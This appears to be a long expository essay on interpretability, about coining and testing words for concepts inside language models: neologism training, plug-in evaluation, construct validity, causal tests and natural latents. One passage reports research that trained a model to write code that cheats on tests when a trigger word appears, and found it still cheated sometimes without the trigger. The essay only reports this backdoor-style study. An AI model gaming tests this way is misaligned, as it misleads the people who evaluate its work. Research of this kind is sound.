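An activation oracle answers in English, and English may have no word for what a model represents. In 2024 the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen illustrated this worry with a thought experiment in which someone can watch a computer's memory change but can't use the computer normally. The computer's program relies on a hash table, an idea new to the observer.

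A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly. To store Alice's phone number, the program calculates a number from the letters of "Alice", say 417, and puts the phone number in slot 417. To look it up, the program repeats the calculation and goes straight to that slot. This method would be hard to discover from the memory alone, because different data fill different slots, the table can occupy a different part of memory on each run, and some programming languages also change the calculation between runs, so the same data end up in different slots.

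With enough recordings, the observer could train a network to predict each state of the memory from the one before. Benson-Tilsen argues that the observer might still not know what a hash table is. Someone who did know could build one without the recordings and explain the idea to somebody else in a few paragraphs. They could also apply the idea elsewhere, for instance by designing another data structure or by recognising a hash table so different from the first that the trained network failed on it.

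A name alone passes none of these tests. In another version, no human knows the mystery structure, and the observer is told that people in the year 3000 will call it "J-trees". The name reveals nothing about how the structure works. But the observer also learns that nobody ever decodes this computer, so people must invent J-trees independently, presumably while working with computers. Benson-Tilsen therefore advises the observer to program a computer for some demanding purpose instead of examining the memory. He compares the observer to researchers who study activations, which is a little harsh because those researchers can also choose a network's inputs and change its activations.

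### The case for coining words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for concepts that people and machines don't share. For example, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, and the program may have been following a general pattern that no human player had noticed. Other researchers have found unfamiliar concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

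Hewitt and colleagues accept that English may already be able to describe any concept, if the description is long enough. They defend new words by pointing out how hard it would be to talk about houses without the word "house", or to form words like "houseboat". Benson-Tilsen gives a similar example from chess. One could tell a beginner that a move weakens the pawn chain by listing which pawn defends which, but a complete list would amount to teaching the beginner what a pawn chain is.

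Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would discourage people from assuming that a machine's concepts match their own. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", whose activation correlated with how positive a text was. Calling its concept "sentiment_M", with M for "machine", would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment. That seems a sensible precaution, though people would still use human sentiment as a starting point for working out what the neuron represents.

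According to the paper, a new word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't make them understand it. The drift argument also begins with a word for something nobody has identified, so a coined word needs something else to fix its meaning.

### How to train a word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tie each new word to a set of examples. A language model represents every token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. The method adds one token for the new word and trains only that token's embedding.

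1. Add the token, and start its embedding as a copy of an existing word's, such as "single" or "accurate".
2. Freeze all the model's other numbers.
3. Add a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to many questions. Pair each question with an answer that has the intended property and with one of the model's ordinary answers.
4. Adjust the embedding to make the intended answers more likely.

The spelling "~short" is for the researchers' benefit. The model receives only the embedding, so it can't infer the meaning from the letters. When the new word isn't used, the model behaves exactly as before.

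For each pair, let c be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of the intended answer, and let r be the same for the ordinary answer. Training minimises

−log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) and β is a constant. The first term shrinks as the intended answer gains on the ordinary one. The second shrinks only if the intended answer becomes more likely than it was before training, so it isn't enough to make the ordinary answer less likely.

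The researchers then ask the model what the word means and test its description by putting it in the word's place, which they call plug-in evaluation. The method began with "~singlesentence", a word for one-sentence answers that they had trained into Gemma 3 4B. Asked for ten synonyms, Gemma falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and made up a pronunciation. One of the synonyms it listed was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap to the training answers' average of 1.2. The same word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

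They then trained words for seven simple properties, each on 2,100 examples, and tested them on 100 new questions. To get the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini turn the answers into one instruction. The figures show how much of the gap each method closed.

| Property of the training answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
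| Long | 36% | 39% | "voluminous", 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | "identical", 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "single", 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | "unparalleled", 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | "tiny", 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

People already have words for all seven properties, so a better test of the original proposal is a word for answers to which Gemini gives a higher probability than it gives a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the trained word, and 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt instead. The earlier paper by Hewitt and colleagues trained a word, "good_M", to mean good by Gemma's own scoring, using the answers that Gemma scored highest and lowest. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was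 "extremely not good_M", Gemma refused to give one. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, so the word reflected its scoring, but the researchers could have learned the same thing by reading the scores.

Sometimes a model doesn't use an existing word as people do. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, asked a small Llama model to help language learners by "recasting", which means repeating a learner's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. The model recast 17% of the sentences that contained mistakes, and mostly corrected the learner openly instead. With a new token trained on eight definitions of recasting, it recast 62%. With the definitions themselves in the prompt, it recast 94%, but it also "recast" 82% of the correct sentences, compared with 41% for the token. For "hallucination", however, a trained token was no better than the English word at discouraging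 made-up answers.

### Synonyms and starting points

Some machine-only synonyms may reflect the starting value of a word's embedding more than what it learned. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The one for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Simply asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so the wording of the request may account for some of the effect. It can't account for all of it, because "record" did not shorten answers in the one-sentence test, where "statement" closed most of the gap. Testing a few dozen randomly chosen words would help show how much the wording matters. "Lack" may also be less strange than it looks, since a person asked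 for "a lack answer" might well leave things out.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found stronger evidence that the starting word can persist. They trained a word for reckless sports advice on each of three models, starting from "thing", and asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym. Qwen most often answered "imbalance" but also gave "risky", "careless" and "negligence". Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo answered "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained copy of "thing". Yet all three models used their word to tell reckless answers from safe ones with at least 93% accuracy. As with injected thoughts, a model's account of a state can be wrong even when the state is real and has effects.

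Plug-in evaluation is a good check on such accounts because it doesn't assume they are true. But it compares effects on a single measure, and different instructions can have the same effect on that measure. The training answers for the "wrong" word came from a model told to make factual errors or other serious mistakes. The long description told Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. It scored 127% because gibberish also counts as wrong, even though writing gibberish is different from making a factual error.

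Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the useful part of its instruction for "like" on how often Gemma used the word in its answers, not on Gemma's description of it. Gemma's answers to the twelve questions also conflicted. It described "wrong" responses as showing a complete failure to understand the prompt, but elsewhere described the tone as friendly and helpful.

### What a trained word refers to

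"~short" refers to something definite if it means the list of numbers, but few people would want to talk about those numbers. Whether it refers to a single property of answers is less clear. The answers used to define it came from a model told to be as concise as possible, so they probably also had fewer headings, caveats and examples than usual. Asking for a list of every country in Africa could separate some of these properties, because the list would be long even without commentary.

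The training also leaves open how a word should work in other sentences. Five of the words in the table closed 101% of the gap on average when the request was worded as in training, but only 75% when it was worded differently. Training with varied wording raised the second figure to 96%. This improves on operationalism, which would have treated each wording as a separate concept. But when Africa and Holmes trained words on two smaller models only through requests like "Give me a ~short answer", in 11 of 12 cases the models failed to use the words reliably to recognise the property. People who can give a short answer when asked can normally also tell whether someone else's answer is short.

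Words with the same training can have different effects. Africa and Holmes trained several words on one model to stand for code that cheats by working only on the test it was shown. They then trained the model on examples of cheating, each preceded by one of these words, so that it would learn to cheat only when the word was present. When the word was absent, the model still cheated on 4.4% of new problems after training with one word and 13.7% after training with another, although the words had scored similarly in earlier tests. Training had not fully determined what each word did, much as the toy theory of belief fitted two quantities in the second network.

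Inspecting a new word's embedding doesn't settle what the word means. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) reports that embeddings that work equally well for a visual concept can lie almost anywhere in the embedding space. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that interpreting an embedding through the ordinary words with the most similar embeddings is often misleading and gives contradictory results.

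A new word can also convey a theme without the details. Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article that a language model had made up about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. With the first token, the model answered factual questions correctly. With the second, it described a famous tower in Uruguay but invented names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. When it had to complete a sentence about the tower's location, Buenos Aires and Montevideo were both likely completions. The Eiffel Tower token only had to direct the model to something it already represented. That is encouraging for people who want words for a model's existing concepts, but they would have no encyclopaedia article to check the answers against.

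Most trained words won't work unchanged in another model, which may use embeddings of a different length and will usually respond differently to the same numbers. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* found that most of its embeddings were specific to one model. Some do transfer between closely related models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes embeddings trained to help a Qwen model find objects in images, which still improved a newer Qwen's score by 0.8 points out of 100. "Lack" moved from Gemma to Gemini more easily because it is an English word, but Google built both models, so a test on another company's model would be more informative. If "~short" names whatever state its embedding produces in Gemma, the word may refer to nothing in another model. If it names a kind of answer, researchers can train a new embedding for it on the same examples.

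Some coined words come from the model itself and have no training examples behind them. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a new word, "~kidmode", for Mistral 7B, using 1,030 pairs of answers, one written for schoolchildren and the other highly technical. The word closed 69.2% of the gap, but only 23.4% when combined with a word for short answers. When asked to describe "~kidmode" answers, Mistral sometimes used words of its own, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trying to write "~kidmode", which its training had never required.

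People who disagree about what "~kidmode" means can read the 1,030 pairs or measure the word's effect on new answers. For "Mutexpoitary", they have only the model's explanation, and the model would probably have explained any other string of letters just as readily. But researchers can find a test for a word after it is coined, as they did for "gene". They could ask Mistral for "a poornessily answer", check whether the answer is simpler than usual, and repeat the request with other made-up words of similar length.

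## Which tests can fix what a term refers to

If requests for "a poornessily answer" produced simpler answers than usual, that would show that Mistral's invented word has an effect. It wouldn't show which property the word refers to, since shorter words, fewer caveats and a childish tone all make an answer simpler. The same problem arose with truth directions, dictionary items and goals. A useful test has to give different results depending on which candidate the word refers to. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have proposed several general tests, which rule out different candidates.

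### Carrying information, using it and getting it wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three requirements for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input.

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

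A probe that works on new inputs meets the information requirement, and control tasks help rule out a probe that has only memorised its labels. To test for use, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the network does worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so the researcher has to remove it in a way that leaves no plausible probe able to recover it. The same activations also carry information about other properties, and probes for those properties should give roughly the same answers after the removal as before.

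Suppose BERT, an early Google language model, correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" after "The man with the children". A researcher thinks BERT represents which nouns are singular, removes that information, and finds that BERT no longer prefers either verb. If the intervention also scrambled BERT's information about the sentence's structure, that could be why. To support the researcher's hypothesis, the network also has to do worse in the expected way. Harding gives an example in which a model puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". A shift to 50% each suggests that the model has lost information about whether the subject is singular, but a shift to 99% on "was" doesn't, even if "was" is a worse answer, because "was" is also singular.

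To illustrate a test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone proposes this is because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving everything else alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should now be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

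The possibility of error matters because of what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says any theory of representation has to deal with. Suppose a state occurs in someone's brain whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a fox at dusk. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the fox caused a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or fox at dusk" and was correct both times. On that view no state could ever be wrong, because its meaning would include anything that caused it.

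BERT's state for "waltzes" could similarly mean "verb, or noun that looks like a verb". That meaning fits everything that triggers the state, but it fits less well with what the later layers do, because they process the sentence as if it had a verb there, and BERT's performance improves when the researcher corrects the state. Harding's test therefore settles the content partly from the state's effects and from how the result compares with what the task requires.

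*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation requirement, arguing that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success. A deer that treats every rustle as a predator is nearly always wrong but may live longer as a result. If survival is the only measure of success, correcting the deer's state would not improve its results, and Harding's test would miss most of its errors. The paper also objects that Harding's requirements depend on the task, so the same activations might represent a property in one task and not in another. This is a real drawback, but without a task, a researcher needs another way to determine what counts as a mistake. Some philosophers look at what a state evolved or learned to do, which for a language model would presumably mean looking at its training.

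Harding says that the three requirements do little to make content determinate. If two properties nearly always occurred together in training, there may be no intervention that changes the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding suggests that there may then be no fact about which property the activations represent. Using interchange interventions to correct a mistake is also problematic, because the researcher has to assume that the network represented the source input correctly.

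### A network of lawlike links

Psychologists face the same problem with properties they can't observe. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss how to defend the claim that a test measures something for which there is no accepted standard. They argue that a construct, such as anxiety, gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They call these laws a nomological network.

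One of their examples is a questionnaire meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But an ambitious student might also sweat at that news, so the questionnaire could be measuring academic ambition. In further studies, scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity members' ratings of how tense someone is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt someone's thinking. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, although one would expect them to if the questionnaire measured ambition. The results as a whole therefore fit anxiety better than ambition.

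The network of laws serves as the theory T in the Ramsey-Lewis method, as Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions did for belief. Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a measure can become better than the standard people first used to check it. People initially trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then gave more regular results than touch, such as nearly constant melting points, and physicists eventually explained why. We now trust a thermometer over our hands when the two disagree. In principle, we could also come to trust a probe over some of the human labels it was trained on, but only after it had fitted into a similar set of laws.

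Cronbach and Meehl also consider psychologists who don't share a network. If one uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. This is the fourth step of the drift argument. Their remedy is for anyone who proposes a test to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. They say that when a network has few links, the meaning of its constructs is "underdetermined". Many networks may be like this. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says few researchers have followed the advice to test their measures against a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

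### Agreement between methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this idea into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates all the results. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measurements of different traits should correlate more weakly (discriminant validity).

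Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model counts each of 1,000 statements as true and how familiar it finds each one. The researcher measures both properties with probes and also by asking the model. Here are invented correlations for two models.

| Pair of measurements | What they share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth by probe, truth by asking | Trait | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Familiarity by probe, familiarity by asking | Trait | 0.65 | 0.35 |
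| Truth by probe, familiarity by probe | Method | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Truth by asking, familiarity by asking | Method | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Truth by probe, familiarity by asking | Neither | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Familiarity by probe, truth by asking | Neither | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In Model A, the highest correlations are between measurements of the same trait, as they should be. In Model B, the truth probe has a correlation of 0.40 with the other measurement of truth, but it agrees almost as well with the answers about familiarity (0.35) and twice as well with the familiarity probe (0.80). Both probes are probably picking up much the same thing, which could be how ordinary the wording is. A paper that reported only the 0.40 might look moderately encouraging because it would leave out the correlations with familiarity.

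The Mechanistic Validity website, which adapts these ideas to claims about the insides of networks, warns that two methods may agree only because they share an assumption or because one started from the other's results. Its example concerns attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. One method changes activations and identifies 26 heads as the circuit for a task. Another looks only at the weights and identifies 24, of which 20 are also on the first list. Together the lists contain 30 different heads, so the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67. This agreement would be good evidence because the methods have so little in common.

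The procedure can't separate traits that nobody included. If both the truth probe and the model's answers follow popular opinion, they will agree with each other and differ from familiarity, and Model A's table will look the same. Adding popular opinion as a third trait could expose the problem.

### Whether the property causes the measurement

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They think psychologists went wrong by relying on correlation and meaning instead. A barometer, for example, measures air pressure because pressure moves its needle. Its readings also correlate with storms, but it wouldn't measure storms however strong that correlation became.

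The statistician Brian Everitt held nearly the opposite view. In a passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), he complains that researchers name the factors they extract from test scores and then treat those factors as real. He takes "verbal ability" to be shorthand for the fact that certain test scores correlate, which makes it an intervening variable rather than the hypothetical construct that Borsboom and colleagues need.

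Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks which account suits claims that language models can reason, and chooses Cronbach and Meehl's. On that account, a nomological network gives "reasoning" a meaning without requiring anyone to show that an inner attribute exists. The causal account requires reasoning to exist as an attribute inside the model, and it is unclear what that would mean. Interpretability research could supply evidence, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. A third account, developed by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, is about whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben thinks it leaves too much open about what the score measures.

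Borsboom and colleagues objected that hardly any psychological term has a network good enough to identify it. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical problem, since psychologists can't easily give the same people hundreds of tests, whereas researchers can run a model on any number of benchmarks. They could start from an established theory of human abilities, which predicts, for example, that reasoning scores rise with working memory and have little to do with emotional intelligence. If a model's results don't fit, either the benchmark or the theory may be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, and accepts that changing the theory also changes what "reasoning" means.

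The case for using a term without claiming that the internal state exists is good for benchmarks, where people mainly want to describe and predict behaviour. It is weaker for activations, because someone who says "this direction is the model's belief" has already claimed that the belief exists.

The causal account changes too, because any probe meets half of it. A probe calculates its reading from activations, so something in the network exists and causes the reading, whatever the probe measures. It is harder to show that this something is belief and not popularity or confidence. That requires specifying what belief should do, and a researcher can use a network of laws to specify it. Some of the laws have to be causal, since Newman's objection showed that a description of structure alone is too easy to satisfy. For activations, the two accounts therefore work better together than separately.

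*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, also by Borsboom and colleagues, argues that a model of the differences between people doesn't by itself support causal claims about what happens within one person. Suppose that across fifty language models, benchmark scores for reasoning rise with those for memory. Larger models might be better at both, without any one model containing a part that serves both. A claim about one model's activations needs evidence from changes within that model, which researchers can produce by intervening or by training in a property, as they do with planted objectives.

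### Causal relevance and causal role

If intervening on a component changes the output, that shows the component matters, but not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) centers on this distinction and draws on decades of similar problems in neuroscience. It proposes five principles, plus a preliminary one that applies to the other five.

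| Principle | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| 0. What researchers find depends on how they measure | The results of swapping activations vary with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output |
| 1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis | In the prefrontal cortex, task information is still readable from a population after researchers leave out the individually selective neurons |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information the system uses | The category of an object is readable across much of the human visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it |
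| 3. Separate causal relevance from causal role | Silencing a region of a finch's brain and destroying it have different effects |
| 4. Separate the roles of components from how they are organised | One half of a mouse's brain can restore activity in the other |
| 5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the unit | Dictionary items differ between training runs, but the subspaces they cover are more stable |

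The finch experiments explain the third principle. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its song breaks down at once, which suggests the region produces the song. But when they permanently destroy the region, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that normally receive signals from the region. Experiments on language models can produce the opposite error. When researchers remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so a head can look less important than it is. In both cases, the measured effect depends on the rest of the system as well as on the part the researchers changed.

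Hu and colleagues recommend finding a component's role by stating what operation it performs, then working out what else should change as a result, where and when, and what should stay the same. Suppose that pushing activations along some direction makes a model answer "yes" when asked whether a statement is true. The direction might represent the statement's truth, or it might just make the model more agreeable. To test this, a researcher could apply the same push and ask whether the statement is false. The model should now say "no" if the direction represents truth, but "yes" again if it makes the model agreeable. Repeating the original experiment would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict the same result.

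Roles alone also don't determine how the parts work together. When mice prepare to move, neurons in both halves of one brain region are active. Each half might maintain this activity alone, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Hu and colleagues needed both interventions to conclude that either half can maintain the preparation and restore it in the other.

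These principles help most when researchers already have rival descriptions to compare. If two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention, as the two algorithms for the XOR network do, the principles don't rule out either one.

### Variables that two observers must share

All the tests so far examine a particular system. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask when two observers who explain the same data with different hidden variables must be referring to the same thing. They mention Quine's worry that two theories can make identical predictions but have quite different contents. *Natural Latents* gives conditions that rule this out for at least one variable.

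Call two parts of the data X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable can have either of these properties.

- Mediation: once we know the variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed box is roughly a natural latent. We can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one portion give us almost no information about those in a distant portion.

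The main theorem says that if Λ has mediation and Λ′ has redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. The reason is that anything we can learn from both parts separately is information that they share, and everything they share goes through Λ. The result also holds approximately. Let H(Λ′ | Λ) be the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Then

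H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med and ε_red measure how far the variables fall short of perfect mediation and redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% heads. Once we know the bias, the first batch gives us no more information about the second, so the bias has perfect mediation and ε_med is 0. Now let Λ′ be whichever side came up more often in the first batch. We can usually tell this from the second batch too, since a coin that favours heads will almost certainly give more heads both times unless it is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 tosses shows the bias to within roughly 3 percentage points, so the doubtful coins are those between about 47% and 53%. They make up about 6% of the possibilities, and the uncertainty for them is about one bit, so the average over all coins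 is about 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation). The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority side.

The majority side is not a natural latent, because it does not satisfy mediation. If we know only that heads is the majority side, seeing 900 heads in the first batch still makes 900 heads in the second much more likely. The bias does satisfy mediation, and each batch gives a close estimate of it, so it is approximately a natural latent.

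Suppose Alice describes the coin by its chance of heads and Bob by the odds of heads against tails. Both variables are approximately natural latents, so by the theorem each must roughly determine the other. Here they do so exactly, since a 60% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 2. But Bob might instead use the complete record of the first batch. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once we know the first batch, seeing it again adds nothing. Alice can still estimate her variable from Bob's record, but nobody can recover the record from the coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell use this case to prove that their conditions are necessary. Bob could use the record of either batch, so Alice can be sure that her variable follows from his only if she can recover hers from each batch alone.

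This gives Lewis's idea of naturalness some mathematical content, because people can check for mediation and redundancy, at least when they know the probabilities.

The guarantee holds only if the observers make the same predictions about the two parts, agree on how to divide the data, and use variables that account for everything the parts have in common. Many sets of data have no natural latent. If the data are divided so that each toss is a separate part, the bias is no longer redundant, because a single toss gives very little information about it. An average can also hide the disputed cases. The average of 0.12 bits looks negligible, but when a coin is nearly fair, knowing its bias leaves the majority side almost completely uncertain. Two concepts of belief might similarly agree on ordinary facts but differ on "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street".

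A more serious problem for questions of reference is that "determines" allows any function, however complicated. The chance of heads and the chance of tails determine each other, and so do a reward function and its reverse. The theorem therefore can't establish whether a machine prefers tea or coffee. It also has the same problem as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, since a variable may be determined by a network's activations and still be useless to anyone who can't find the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that observers would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

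### What each test excludes

The table applies these tests to the claim that a direction in a model's activations is the model's belief about whether a statement is true. Each row covers the case where the direction has passed that row's test.

| Test | Rivals it excludes | Rivals it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Labels that the probe memorised | Anything that accompanies truth in the test statements, whether or not the model uses it |
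| Removing the information (Harding) | Information that the model carries but doesn't use, and properties the researcher held constant | Properties that nobody held constant or that can't change separately |
| Correcting a mistake (Harding) | Contents such as "true, or false but persuasive", on which the model was never mistaken | Properties that are wrong in the same cases, such as what the model accepts for the task |
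| Network of laws (Cronbach and Meehl) | Properties with different links to other measurements | Anything with the same links, which may be a great deal if the network is small |
| Several traits and methods (Campbell and Fiske) | Effects of a single method, and the other traits in the table | Traits missing from the table that affect every method |
| Causing the reading (Borsboom and colleagues) | Properties that only correlate with the reading | Competing descriptions of whatever does cause it |
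| Interchange intervention | States whose effects differ from those the proposed algorithm predicts | Other algorithms that predict the same swaps, especially if the maps are flexible |
| Predicting the role (Hu and colleagues) | Other causes of the same output, such as a tendency to agree | Roles that predict the same changes everywhere anyone looked |
| Natural latent (Wentworth and Lorell) | Variables that explain only some of what the parts share, or that include details of one part | Recoded and reversed versions of the same variable |
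| Planted belief | Directions that don't respond to what researchers trained in | Side effects of the training, such as a sense that the statement is surprising |
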